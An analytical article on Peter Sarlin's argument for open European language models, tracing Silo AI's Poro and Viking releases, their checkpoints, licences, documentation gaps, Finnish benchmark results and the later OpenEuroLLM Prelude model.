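# Peter Sarlin's case for open AI models

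## Peter Sarlin, Silo AI and the models it released

Peter Sarlin is a Finnish machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur who co-founded Silo AI in Helsinki in 2017. The company at first built AI systems for large industrial firms. As chief executive, Sarlin argued that Europe needs its own open models. Silo AI tried to supply them with Poro and Viking, two families of language models that it developed with the University of Turku and that anyone can download. The US chipmaker AMD bought Silo AI in 2024 for about $665 million.

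### Career

Sarlin spent most of his early career abroad. According to an early 2025 *Interview Of The Week* in The Innovator, he has a doctorate in machine learning and held academic posts, one of them a tenured professorship, at Imperial College London, the London School of Economics, Goethe University Frankfurt and elsewhere. He also worked at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund. In 2017 he moved back to Finland. Instead of returning to a tenured post, he worked with five co-founders to spin Silo AI out of a company he had started in 2011.

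For its first five years, Silo AI did research and development for clients such as Rolls-Royce, Philips and Allianz, and took no venture capital. Sarlin told The Innovator that the company raised outside money only in 2022, to move into products and release multilingual models. SiloGen, the arm that made the open models, began work late that year. It was also a business, and the posts announcing the free models promoted its platform for custom ones.

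When AMD announced the purchase in July 2024, heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Sarlin would stay to lead the team, which became AMD Silo AI. In January 2025 he announced that his private foundation would fund 13 professorships in Finland. He has since left AMD. In March 2026 AIChief's *Ahead of Quantum Computing*, a summary of a TechCrunch story, reported that he had stepped down as head of the unit eighteen months after the sale and now chaired two startups, NestAI and QuTwo.

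NestAI works on "physical AI" (AI for machines that act in the physical world) and focuses on defence. Söderlund (2026), in *Finska AI-miljardären tar sitt bolag till Sverige*, reported in August that Sarlin was taking the company into Sweden. QuTwo makes software to prepare businesses for quantum computing. It grew out of PostScriptum, a venture builder Sarlin founded to foster European technological sovereignty, according to The Quantum Insider's *After $655 Million Exit, Silo AI Founder Leads Quantum Startup Launch*. (The headline figure looks like a slip, since the article itself and other accounts give $665 million.) Tech.eu's *Peter Sarlin's AI startup Qutwo hits €325M valuation months after launch* reported that investors valued QuTwo at €325 million by May 2026.

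### Weights, checkpoints and degrees of openness

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a comparatively short program that computes with them. The "34B" in a model's name means it has roughly 34 billion weights. Training sets their values. The model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. This repeats over billions or trillions of tokens.

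The result is a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so most users need a tuned version. AMD Silo AI's *Poro 2 70B Instruct Model Card* describes the steps for the larger model in the 2025 Poro 2 family. The team first made a base model, then trained it on 1.4 million examples of instructions with suitable responses, and finally on comparisons between better and worse answers. It released the weights from all three stages.

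A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one point in training. The page for the largest Viking model, LumiOpen's *Viking 33B*, offers twenty of them, one for every 100 billion tokens. The Finnish team uses the name LumiOpen on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. The checkpoints let outside researchers study the model partway through training as well as after it.

Developers differ in how much of a model they release. With a closed model, outsiders can only send requests to the owner's service. With an open-weight model, they can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and alter it, but the developer may disclose nothing about how it made the model, and the licence may restrict its use. Open-source AI is a stricter standard that requires a licence without use restrictions, the code, and enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild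 the model.

Licences for open-weight models vary. Poro 34B and Viking carry Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use, changes and redistribution. Meta's Llama models come with Meta's own terms. *Continued Pretraining* (Zosa, Luoma and colleagues, 2025), the AMD Silo AI team's technical account of Poro 2, warns that such terms may limit what developers can do with a model or its outputs. Companies often write "open source" where "open-weight" would be more accurate. LumiOpen's *Poro 2 Long Base Model* page, for instance, describes a model under a Llama licence as "fully open source".

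### The releases

In August 2023 the University of Turku (2023) announced that its language-technology group, TurkuNLP, would join SiloGen in building open models for all official European languages, including the largest open-source language model in the world. The partners had about 15 million hours of processor time and access to LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, that runs on AMD chips. They also had text that an EU-funded project, High Performance Language Technologies, had been collecting since early 2022.

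The partners have not produced the record-sized model. The largest model they trained from scratch has 34.2 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as BLUUMI, an earlier open model with 176 billion that Silo AI used for comparison.

That model was Poro 34B, named after the Finnish word for reindeer. Silo AI published the first checkpoints on 12 November 2023, with 30% of training done, according to *Poro* (2023), a Silo AI post that AMD now hosts. Too little digital text exists in Finnish to train a strong model on Finnish alone, so the team added English and program code, expecting some of what the model learned from them to carry over to Finnish. Training ended in February 2024 after 1 trillion tokens, according to AMD's *Europe's Open Language Model Poro* (2024). The training ran on 512 AMD processors, and Sarlin told TNW (2024) that this proved the team could train language models on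 AMD hardware instead of Nvidia's. AMD had an obvious interest in that experience and bought the company within months.

Viking followed in three sizes, with twice as much training text and four more languages. Silo AI published checkpoints from all three models on 4 April 2024, according to AMD's *Viking 7B/13B/33B* (2024). By 15 May, training was complete for the 7B model, 85% complete for the 13B and 65% complete for the 33B, according to AMD's *Viking 7B* (2024). Viking 13B came next. Silo AI announced the full 33B model in an undated post, but the file dates on LumiOpen's *Viking-33B* page put the final weights at about October 2024. Part of the model's description on Hugging Face still lists it as partly trained, at 1.3 trillion tokens, although the available checkpoints run to the full 2 trillion.

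| Model | Finished version | Training text | Languages, besides code | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B | February 2024 | 1 trillion tokens | Finnish, English | Apache 2.0 |
| Viking 7B | May 2024 | 2 trillion tokens | Danish, Finnish, Icelandic, Norwegian, Swedish, English | Apache 2.0 |
| Viking 13B | Between May and about October 2024 | 2 trillion tokens | As Viking 7B | Apache 2.0 |
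| Viking 33B | About October 2024 | 2 trillion tokens | As Viking 7B | Apache 2.0 |
| Poro 2 8B and 70B | Spring 2025 | 165 billion tokens on top of Llama 3.1 | Finnish, English | Llama community licences |
| Poro 2 8B Long | August 2026 | About 4 billion tokens on top of Poro 2 8B | Finnish, English | Llama 3.1 community licence |

The Finnish team trained Viking from scratch, using an architecture that resembles that of Meta's Llama 2. For Poro 2, the team instead took the weights of two Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and trained them further. This method, called continued pretraining, costs a fraction of what training a model from scratch does.

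The main difficulty is that a model trained mostly on new text tends to lose abilities it had before. In a trial run on 50 billion tokens (70% Finnish, 25% English, 4% program code and no mathematics), Zosa and colleagues saw the smaller model's mathematics scores fall substantially. When they replaced the code with mathematical text, the model kept most of its ability in English and improved in Finnish, even though the added text was mainly English. The final mix therefore included Finnish, English, code and mathematics.

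Sources differ on the release date. The European Open Source AI Index's *Poro* (2026) entry gives March 2025. Featherless AI, which hosts models, dates the smaller base model to 27 May in *Llama-Poro-2-8B-base* (2025). The team published its technical account on 18 June. The May date is probably closest for the weights, at least for the smaller model.

The latest addition is Poro 2 8B Long, which can take in 131,072 tokens of text at once, sixteen times as many as before, according to AMD's *Extending Context and Exploring Multilingual Reasoning with Poro 2 Long* (6 August 2026). AMD released it with a preview model that works through mathematical problems in Finnish or English, and said it expected Poro 3, a stronger reasoning model, later in the year. Poro 3 does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, though a release in the last few weeks could easily have gone unnoticed.

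### Two models under one name

The Poro 2 mentioned in press coverage from late 2023 is a different model from the Poro 2 of 2025. Silo AI announced on 30 November 2023 that it had begun training a model of that name, and Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Europe’s Open Language Model Family Poro Extends Checkpoints, Languages and Modalities* (2023) preserves the original wording. TNW's *Silo AI releases checkpoint on mission to democratise LLMs* (2023) repeated the name the next day. No model called Poro 2 came out for well over a year.

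The announced model was almost certainly Viking. It was to cover English, Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic and code, in several sizes, under Apache 2.0. Viking has exactly those languages and that licence, and it came in three sizes. The announced design and Viking both include flash attention and grouped query attention, which make the computation more efficient, and rotary embeddings, which keep track of word order. The timing also fits, since the team dates the start of Viking 33B's training to September 2023.

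AMD's copy of the announcement, *Europe’s Open Language Model Family Poro Extends Checkpoints, Languages and Modalities* (2023), has also been edited to replace "Poro 2" with "a model family" and remove the list of the model's features. Perhaps AMD wanted to free the name for the 2025 model. There seems to be no public explanation, so the identification remains an inference, but it is hard to think of another model that would fit.

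TNW reported that Poro 2 would handle images through a partnership with LAION, a non-profit that publishes large datasets, but Viking works only with text. Silo AI's own announcement promised vision for "upcoming model generations" and did not include it among Poro 2's features. An older article about an Apache-licensed Poro 2 for the Nordic languages is about Viking, and its claims do not apply to the Llama-based model now called Poro 2.

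### Sarlin's part in the releases

Sarlin was chief executive of Silo AI, then still independent, when it released Poro 34B and Viking 7B. These models are the best evidence of what he meant by an open model. Silo AI finished Viking 33B after the company was sold, but he still headed the team and is listed as one of six authors in the model's citation on Hugging Face. Viking 33B therefore belongs with the first two models, as does Viking 13B, whether it was released before or after the sale.

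Sarlin's views are harder to infer from Poro 2. He led the unit in early 2025 and, if the reported timing of his departure is right, was probably still in charge when the models came out that spring. But AMD owned the unit by then, and neither the model card nor the technical account lists him as an author. The decision to build on Llama shows what AMD Silo AI did under him, but it is weak evidence of what he thought best. Poro 2 8B Long appeared months after he had left, so it is not evidence of his views, and Poro 3 won't be either.

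When the programme began, Sarlin said in the University of Turku announcement that base models "aligned with European values" were imperative for digital sovereignty, by which he meant Europe's control over the technology it depends on. He wanted the training data to represent the region's people and organisations, the models to comply with its rules, including those on privacy, and Europe to have a say in where applications and their economic value arise. He told TNW that Europe needs models suited to its languages and cultures, and he told VentureBeat in November 2023 that publishing checkpoints during training offered a transparency that other projects had not. The argument about helping researchers comes mainly from his company, which said the checkpoints would let people without the means to train a large model see how training works. Sampo Pyysalo, his partner at Turku, said that openness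 ensures accountability and equal access.

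## Transparency and reuse by researchers

In a November 2023 interview with VentureBeat, Sarlin claimed that no other project had been so open about its training, and he called publishing checkpoints throughout training "fairly new". He wanted users to have "full visibility" into how developers built their models. He also said Silo AI had put a lot of effort into making both the data and the model "regulatory compliant by design".

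Compliance mattered to Silo AI's corporate clients, and Sarlin said that large companies had worried for some time about what regulation would look like and which models they could use. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, so a manufacturer that built a product around a model might later have to replace it, or to produce documents about its training that only the developer had. Sarlin didn't explain how openness would help, but presumably a client's own engineers and lawyers could check a well-documented model instead of relying on the vendor's word, as they would with a closed one. Weights alone wouldn't be enough for that, since nobody can tell from 34 billion numbers where the training text came from.

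### The checkpoint programme

Silo AI called its programme Poro Research Checkpoints. While training Poro 34B on a trillion tokens, the team saved a public copy of the weights about every 100 billion tokens, or roughly every 24,000 updates. The *Poro 34B Model Card* shows how to load any of the copies by changing one label in a few lines of code.

The first three checkpoints came out with the announcement in mid-November 2023. The next two followed at the end of the month, when Silo AI reported that training was half complete. The file history in LumiOpen's *Poro-34B* (2023) dates the sixth to 4 December and the seventh to 14 December. It also shows that the team uploaded its first weights, trained on just under 300 billion tokens, on 19 October, so outsiders followed the early part of training several weeks late. The final model card links to test results for every checkpoint.

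Researchers can use checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, to see when it learned an ability, which the final weights alone don't show. They run the same test on each copy and compare the scores, which may rise steadily, jump suddenly or level off long before training ends. A falling score suggests later training damaged an ability the model already had. Researchers can also look inside each copy to see when a particular component developed its function. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), for example, used checkpoints from other models to trace how they learn to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words, and how the components that track context specialise during training.

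Luukkonen, Burdge and six colleagues, including Sarlin, tested Poro's Finnish after every tenth of its training (*Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality*, 2024). By the first checkpoint, Poro had already passed the best earlier Finnish-only model, which had trained on 300 billion tokens. Poro had seen about 13 billion tokens of Finnish by then, assuming the mix of languages stayed constant throughout training. The final score alone couldn't have shown how early the benefit of mixing languages appeared.

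Poro's ten public checkpoints give a coarse record of training, though, and the first comes after nearly 24,000 updates. Much of what interests researchers happens very early. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) examined one family of models at twenty points in training, eleven of them within the first 512 updates.

### Earlier projects

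Sarlin's claim to novelty was too strong. The models in those two studies were mostly Pythia, which the non-profit research group EleutherAI released in early 2023, months before the Poro programme began. Pythia models now range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and each comes with 154 checkpoints. *Pythia* (2023) reports that all the models saw the same data in the same order, and that researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact text the model had seen by then. Poro's model card gives the overall mix of text but not the order, so researchers who see a Finnish score jump between two checkpoints can't use the card to find which documents the model saw between them.

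Pythia wasn't the first model with public intermediate checkpoints either. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) notes that the developers of BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters, had also disclosed theirs. The Finnish team must have known BLOOM well, because Poro uses its architecture.

A narrower version of the claim may hold, since few developers seem to have published checkpoints of a large model while still training it. AMD's copy of the launch post calls Poro "one of the first projects" to give such access, although it also calls the access "unprecedented". For most research, a checkpoint is just as useful a year later. The main benefit of releasing checkpoints during training is probably that a developer can't quietly abandon a run that goes badly.

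### How open the releases are

The European Open Source AI Index, a non-profit resource at Radboud University, records what developers have disclosed about each model. It covers Viking and the Llama-based Poro 2 models but not Poro 34B, so the first column below relies on the Poro 34B model card and paper.

| Item | Poro 34B | Viking | Poro 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published, with checkpoints | Published, with checkpoints | Published for three stages of training |
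| Pretraining data | Sources, proportions and repetitions listed | Three sources named, exact details unpublished | Added text listed, Llama's original data undisclosed |
| Fine-tuning data | None (base model) | None (base models) | Published |
| Training code | Published | No details released | Published |
| Documentation | Model card and research paper | Model card and blog posts | Model card and long technical post |
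| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0, unclear whether it covers code | Llama community licences |

Poro 34B comes closest to what Sarlin promised. Its model card breaks down the trillion training tokens into 54% English web text, 32% program code, 13% Finnish, and small amounts of translated sentence pairs and public-domain books. It lists about a dozen Finnish sources, including Wikipedia, news archives and a discussion forum. The paper adds the training settings and links to the code.

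There is also some evidence here for compliance by design. Luukkonen and colleagues left out two collections from the National Library of Finland because copyright prevented them from sharing the texts, and removed the books from their main English dataset because of the books' copyright status. The first decision helped shrink the Finnish data from roughly 40 billion tokens to 32 billion, a significant loss for a language already short of text. But leaving out the most obvious problems doesn't establish that the rest complies, since about 84% of the remaining Finnish text came from web crawls, which usually contain copyrighted and personal material.

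Viking is a much weaker case. In March 2026, the European Open Source AI Index's *Viking* entry recorded that the developers had still not published the exact data or any details of the training code. In August, nearly two years after the final weights came out, LumiOpen still promised on its Viking 33B page to release full details of the dataset "soon", and made a similar promise about test results. Silo AI had nonetheless announced the model as "fully open source" and described the training framework in the same terms.

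The index's rating of the code may be slightly harsh. Viking's card mentions a modified version of Megatron-DeepSpeed, a training framework that the team also adapted for Poro, and the team published the Poro version. A researcher could start from that, but would have to guess how much had changed. The missing data details are a more serious problem. For example, a researcher who doesn't know how much Icelandic text Viking was trained on can't relate its progress in Icelandic to the amount of text. A company's lawyers could check the data little better than they could with a closed model. Since Sarlin led the team throughout Viking's development, the missing data details count against his claim more than anything about Poro 2 does.

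The Poro 2 team published nearly everything it added to Llama, but it couldn't disclose the data Llama itself was trained on. According to the index's entry for Poro, that data is "nowhere disclosed or documented". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, argues in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that Llama's licence also restricts what people can use the models for and breaks the rule against discriminating between users.

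Meta's terms also apply to the data that the Finnish team published. About 1.35 million of the 1.4 million examples in the instruction collection have responses that the team generated with a Llama model, and LumiOpen's *Llama Poro 2 Long Base* lists the collection under a Llama licence.

Sarlin's partner at Turku, Pyysalo (2025), distinguished open-weight models from fully open ones more strictly than the company has. In *Towards Open Foundation Models for Europe*, a June 2025 talk at a Bank of Finland conference, he argued that people need to understand a model's data and training process to trust it, and that science requires that others can recreate the model. Nobody outside Meta can recreate Poro 2, because nobody else knows what data Llama was trained on.

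Even so, the European Open Source AI Index appears to rate Poro 2 as more open than Viking. In August 2026, it listed Poro 25th and Viking 72nd, with Pythia eighth. The index doesn't state how it orders the list, but well-documented models cluster at the top and undisclosed ones at the bottom. If the list is ordered by openness, Poro 2, which has restrictive terms, ranked well above Viking, which is under Apache 2.0, because Poro 2's developers had documented their own work better.

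### The continued-pretraining playbook

The best example of that documentation is the 2025 playbook by Zosa and colleagues, which explains how AMD Silo AI taught Llama 3.1 Finnish. A group working on another language could follow it without downloading Poro 2. The team published scripts for most of the steps and reported several experiments that didn't work.

To choose a base model, the team first took several candidates, some multilingual and others mainly English, and trained them further on Finnish. A model's initial strength in English best predicted its later strength in Finnish. Llama 3.1 8B adapted better than multilingual models that were weaker in English, perhaps because much of a model's knowledge carries over between languages and the further training mainly has to add Finnish.

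This is a useful rule of thumb, but the tests may exaggerate it. They were mostly machine translations of English benchmarks, which could favour models strong in English. Luukkonen and colleagues had warned of this problem. An older Llama model beat Finnish-only models on a largely translated multiple-choice test, yet wrote far worse Finnish.

The team chose Llama because of its English and because it came in both a small and a large size, despite drawbacks in its licence and its handling of Finnish. Llama splits Finnish words into more tokens than the original Poro does, which makes the model slower to run and means less text fits into its memory.

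Most of the trial runs used the small model. The first run, which used mostly Finnish text, hurt the model's mathematics. Its average scores rose by about 6 percentage points in Finnish but fell by about 10 in English. The team added mathematical text and tried several other changes.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeating the Finnish text two or three times | No reliable gain in Finnish, steady decline in English |
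| Switching between three Finnish datasets | FineWeb2 gave the best results, HPLT v2 the weakest |
| Varying the amount of English–Finnish sentence pairs | Slightly better translation with more pairs, no overall gain |
| Changing the learning rate (the size of each update) | The highest rate tested worked best |

Some of these results cast doubt on choices in the original Poro. For that model, the team had repeated the Finnish text four times and included 8 billion tokens of sentence pairs, which they assumed would help the model connect the two languages. Luukkonen and colleagues acknowledged that they had lacked the resources to test this assumption. The new trials don't prove the earlier choices wrong, because a model trained from scratch may benefit from things that an already trained model doesn't need.

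The result on datasets makes the playbook more credible. HPLT v2 comes from the EU-funded project that took part in building Poro and Viking, and the team reported that it did worst, despite being the largest of the three. (The comparison wasn't exact, because the team used each dataset in full and they differed in size.)

The final mix of 165 billion tokens was 30% Finnish, 30% English, 30% code and 10% mathematics. The models were trained once on the Finnish portion, about 50 billion tokens. The average Finnish score rose from 39 to 50 for the small model and from 60 to 64 for the large one. English scores outside mathematics changed by about a point or less.

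The published mathematics scores look doubtful. In the playbook, the small model's score on a set of English school problems falls from 78 to 55. But *Enabling Language-specific Reasoning in Multilingual Models with Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up a year later by Hakala, Luoma and colleagues (2026), reports only 50 for the original Llama model on the same benchmark, and still 55 for Poro 2. Different test settings seem unlikely to explain this, since Poro 2's score hardly changed. The 78 may belong to Llama's instruction-tuned version. If so, Poro 2 lost no ability on this test, and the 10-point fall in English in the first trial is probably too large as well. Comparisons between the team's own trial runs would still be valid. Anyone can check by running the test again, because the weights are public.

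The decline in programming seems more solid. On a standard coding test, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 57% to 49% for the large model and from 36% to 31% for the small one, even though almost a third of the added text was code. Zosa and colleagues suggest that their code differed in quality or composition from Meta's. Developers usually keep a model from losing earlier skills by mixing some of its original training text with the new text, but the team didn't know what the original text was and had to use substitutes. If the team's explanation is right, the secrecy about Llama's training data contributed to the decline.

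The second half of the playbook covers instruction tuning, for which very little Finnish data existed. The team translated English prompts into Finnish, had a Llama model write up to 64 responses to each prompt, and used a language model to pick the best. The team also tried to filter the responses for fluent Finnish, but people who checked a sample couldn't reliably tell the high-rated ones from the low-rated ones. Other groups can skip that experiment, but they couldn't repeat the training exactly because the team used an older version of its software than the one in its published examples.

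### Who has used the models

The clearest reuse so far is by the developers themselves. They used Poro 34B to translate the prompts for Poro 2, and Silo AI had earlier used its translation ability to create Finnish training data for a chat version of Poro. The team then built the Poro 2 Long models on Poro 2, working with OpenEuroLLM, a project of 20 European organisations to build fully open models. Pyysalo presented OpenEuroLLM's plans in his 2025 talk, so the project hardly counts as an outside user.

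Visible use by others is limited. One developer published compressed versions of Poro 34B for more modest hardware, according to a Hugging Face page. The page for the AMD Silo AI model Poro 2 70B Instruct lists one fine-tuned version and three compressed ones. LumiOpen's *Poro 34B* collection showed about 1,800 monthly downloads for the base model in March 2026, and Viking 33B had 292 in August. Download counts are a poor measure of use because they include automated traffic and don't show how the files were used. Outside papers may well have used the Finnish checkpoints, but the checkpoints have not become a standard research tool.

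Researchers have reused Pythia in several studies. *Start Making Sense(s)* analysed all 154 checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model, and used repeated training runs from different random starting points to check that its results weren't due to chance. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) tested eight sizes of Pythia at 18 points in training to study how models learn to repeat text from earlier in a passage. *The Garden of Forking Paths* chose Pythia over BLOOM because BLOOM's checkpoints covered only one size of model. Other developers have also built on Pythia, which the index lists as the base of two early chat models, Dolly and Open Assistant.

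The same preference would count against Poro 34B, which also comes in one size. Its size is also an obstacle for the people Silo AI most wanted to help, those without the means to train a large model. One checkpoint in LumiOpen's *Poro-34B* repository takes up about 68 gigabytes, and running ten checkpoints takes expensive hardware. Viking should suit this kind of research better because it comes in three sizes, and its 7B model fits on a single graphics card. But until its developers publish the details of the data, researchers who aren't studying the Nordic languages have little reason to choose it over Pythia.

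## European languages, European companies and dependence on US labs

Sarlin makes an economic argument for open models. He says most language models are trained mainly on English, so they serve small languages poorly. An open base model that covers those languages would, he argues, let European companies build their own products. The value of those products would then stay with the companies, and in Europe.

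Sarlin made the first point when Silo AI finished Poro 34B. He thought English-dominated models could manage translation into a language like Finnish but didn't represent the language or the country's culture, according to TNW's *AI model Poro sets new milestones for multilingual LLMs in Europe* (2024). He made the second point in Rumberg's *Peter Sarlin from Silo AI on building a European AI flagship*, a January 2024 interview for the Estonian conference sTARTUp Day, where he said he wanted an open base that European companies could "create value on top of". He told VentureBeat that this value "stays within Europe and stays within that organization". Silo AI and its partners published a proper test of only the first point, and only for Finnish.

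### How well Poro handles Finnish

The Poro 34B paper, which Sarlin co-wrote with Luukkonen and colleagues, is a test of his case. Finnish is difficult for language models because fewer than six million people speak it natively and it has no large close relative that a model could learn from instead. The best earlier Finnish models, FinGPT, were trained on eight passes through about 40 billion tokens of Finnish. The version with 13 billion parameters scored slightly lower than the one with 8 billion, which suggests that too little text was holding the larger model back.

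The team trained Poro on its 32 billion tokens of Finnish four times, because earlier research suggested that repetition quickly loses value after the fourth pass. They used the 542 billion tokens of English once and the 208 billion tokens of code one and a half times. Each pair of translated sentences appeared once as a request to translate into Finnish and once in the other direction.

They then compared Poro with the two FinGPT models and with three open models of similar size that had trained mostly on English.

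| Test | Poro 34B | Llama 33B | MPT 30B | Falcon 40B | FinGPT 8B | FinGPT 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish tasks (average score) | 66.3 | 53.4 | 53.2 | 42.6 | 49.7 | 48.9 |
| English tasks (average score) | 50.6 | 60.0 | 52.6 | 49.9 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
| Programming tasks (average score) | 41.8 | 37.7 | 39.2 | 38.6 | – | – |
| Perplexity on Finnish text (lower is better) | 1.89 | 2.98 | 2.89 | 3.57 | 1.94 | 1.92 |
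| Finnish news texts preferred to Poro's | – | 2.0% | 10.8% | 0.8% | 52.0% | 53.2% |
| Finnish academic texts preferred to Poro's | – | 0.8% | 21.2% | 0.4% | 46.0% | 50.0% |

Poro did best on the Finnish tasks by a wide margin, and its English was about as good as that of MPT and Falcon. It is much larger than the FinGPT models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing languages. But Poro had already overtaken both FinGPT models after its first 100 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so Poro had used about 2.1 × 10²² operations by then. Fully training the two FinGPT models took about 1.4 × 10²² and 2.3 × 10²². Poro did better with similar computing power and far less Finnish, so the English and code in its training data probably explain much of the improvement.

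Poro's results for fluency are weaker. On perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a real text, the Finnish-only models were almost as good as Poro. The team also had the models write Finnish texts from 50 news headlines and 50 thesis titles, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose between Poro's text and a rival's, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4 chose Poro over the English-centred models in 72% to 93% of cases, depending on the rival and the type of text. But on news it chose the small FinGPT model in 52% of cases and Poro in only about 36%, with the rest tied. Luukkonen and colleagues describe Poro as "narrowly behind", which seems to understate the gap. Training on English and code apparently made Poro better at solving problems posed in Finnish without making it write better Finnish.

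The English-centred models in these tests were all open. The paper compares Poro with closed models only in translation, on 100 fairly simple sentences, where GPT-4 did about as well as Poro. The team also trusted GPT-4 to judge Finnish grammar. So in early 2024, a Finnish company willing to use a closed US model could probably already get one with good Finnish. The paper supports Sarlin's first step for the open models of the time, but offers much less evidence about the closed ones he wanted to offer an alternative to.

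Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence for other languages in *TildeOpen LLM*, which describes an open-weight model from the Latvian company Tilde. They cite earlier research in which models such as Llama 3 made a language error in about one word in six when writing freely. In their own human evaluation, TildeOpen made up to ten times fewer errors than Google's Gemma 2 in the languages with the least text. They estimate that nearly 170 million Europeans have a first language that existing base models represent only partly or poorly. These comparisons, too, are with open models, and Google has since replaced Gemma 2.

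### Culture and values

None of Poro's tests measured culture or values. The Finnish tasks are largely translations of an English test collection and include arithmetic. GPT-4 judged the texts Poro generated on grammar, coherence and vocabulary.

Sarlin's reasoning also raises a problem for his own model, Poro. In Tech.eu's *Silo AI's new release Viking 7B, bridges the gap for low-resource languages*, he said that a multilingual model's reasoning ability "descends from dominating languages", so the training text affects which values and social norms the model represents. Poro trained on about four times as much English as Finnish, and its method relies on borrowing from English. If Sarlin is right about where values come from, Poro's values may be mostly those of the English-language web.

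The TildeOpen paper probably comes closest to testing local knowledge. It uses national exams in their original languages because translated tests keep their American context. TildeOpen beat its three rivals on grammar but scored 67% on the exams, against 71% for the best rival. The exams mostly cover school subjects, so they are still a poor measure of culture. The results show that a model can have better grammar in a set of languages without knowing more about the subjects schools teach in those languages.

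### The promise of every EU language

Silo AI meant to extend Poro's method to the rest of the EU. On 4 April 2024, TNW's *Silo AI has built a Nordic LLM family* reported that the company planned to add every official EU language by the end of the year. By mid-May, Sarlin said only that it was "on the right track", according to TNW's *LLMs ‘for all official EU languages’ on horizon for Finnish startup*. In November, CBN's *CEO Peter Sarlin on Silo AI's US$665m acquisition by AMD* reported that Viking would cover more languages as development progressed.

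The company fell far short of its target. The EU has 24 official languages, and Poro and Viking cover four of them: Danish, English, Finnish and Swedish. (Norwegian and Icelandic don't count because Norway and Iceland aren't members.) Poro 2 went back to only Finnish and English. The schedule was never very plausible, since Viking 33B alone took about a year to train.

OpenEuroLLM, a much larger project with the same goal, began in February 2025, with Sarlin as co-lead and Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague as coordinator. Its budget is €37.4 million, partly from the European Commission. According to Charles University, the 20 partners are 11 universities and research organisations, five companies and four supercomputing centres.

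Computing power has been a constraint from the start. In May 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a first grant of 1.5 million GPU hours on LUMI (one GPU hour is an hour's work by one AI processor). Tilde used about that much to train its one model. In December, OpenEuroLLM (2025) reported a further grant of over 10 million hours on four European supercomputers. Hajič said in OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) that the project still needed more for its final models.

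The consortium spent its first year mostly on groundwork. With partners, it built a collection of permissively licensed text that, by its account, matches or beats strong datasets with less permissive licenses. It also helped create an artificial dataset for languages that lack real text, and trained a series of models with 2 billion parameters to find out how much of each language to include.

In March 2026 the consortium was aiming to release an 8B model by the summer. That model appears to have become Prelude 9B, released on 2 December, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026). The consortium Apache-licensed (2.0) the checkpoints, code, training logs and most of the training data, and is still preparing the data from the final phase. Prelude covers every official EU language. A project that Sarlin helped to start has delivered what Silo AI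 promised for 2024, nearly two years late and after he had left AMD.

Companies can't yet use OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* as an assistant, according to its announcement, because it is a base model with no safety training. A version that follows instructions is due within weeks. English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the base model's training text. The other 20% is about 2 trillion tokens, as much as Viking's entire training text. The project has also started on a 32B model, according to its *Prelude 9B* page.

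Other European groups got there first.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Official EU languages | English share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viking 33B | 33 billion | 2 trillion | 4 of 24 | Unpublished |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.6 billion | About 4 trillion | 24 of 24 | About half in an earlier version |
| TildeOpen | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 23 of 24 (all but Greek) | About 20% |
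| Prelude 9B | 9.1 billion | About 10 trillion | 24 of 24 | 80% including mathematics and code |

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes the largest model in a series by universities and companies in several countries, including the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon. The group published its first model, with 1.7 billion parameters, in 2024 and has since released training data and code as well as weights.

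Tilde's team addressed the dominance of English more directly in TildeOpen. They gave the languages roughly equal shares of the first 150 billion training tokens and the last 500 billion. In between, each language's share depended on how much text was available. They trained the model on LUMI, the same supercomputer that Silo AI used. Tilde, a company in a country of under two million people, used about as much text as went into Viking but covered nearly six times as many official EU languages.

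### Who builds on the models

European companies can now choose from several open base models, but Sarlin's second step also requires them to build something. In May 2024 he told Tech.eu that "a large number of different types of organisations" had shown interest in Silo AI's models and ultimately used them, but he didn't name any. He added that base models need further customisation, the service Silo AI sold, before they are really useful.

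It is hard to find a company or public body that has said it runs Poro or Viking in a product. Some may well do so without saying so, since firms have little reason to advertise which model their software uses.

Gosta Labs, a Finnish health-AI firm, is the clearest example of a company that benefited. LUMI reports that Gosta trained its own models on the supercomputer using tools and tutorials that TurkuNLP and Silo AI had developed for Poro and Viking. The company therefore gained from the team's know-how rather than from the Poro and Viking weights.

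A better example of the second step comes from the European Commission, whose translation department released a language model for all 24 official EU languages in July 2026, as Slator reported. The department built it on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, and trained it with text from the EU institutions. But the Commission has an unusually large stock of professionally translated text. A small company that wanted to do the same in Latvian or Maltese would depend much more on the base model's existing ability in that language.

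### Where the value goes

Sarlin asserted the last step of his argument without giving figures for how much value companies had created with open models or where that value had ended up. He also treated a claim about the company and a claim about Europe as one.

The claim about the company is plausible. A firm that builds on a closed model pays for every request, and the model's owner can raise the price or withdraw the model. If the firm instead adapts an Apache-licensed model to its own data, it can keep the result and run it anywhere without paying royalties. But the model doesn't have to be European. A Finnish firm can get most of the same benefits from an open US model, subject to the licence.

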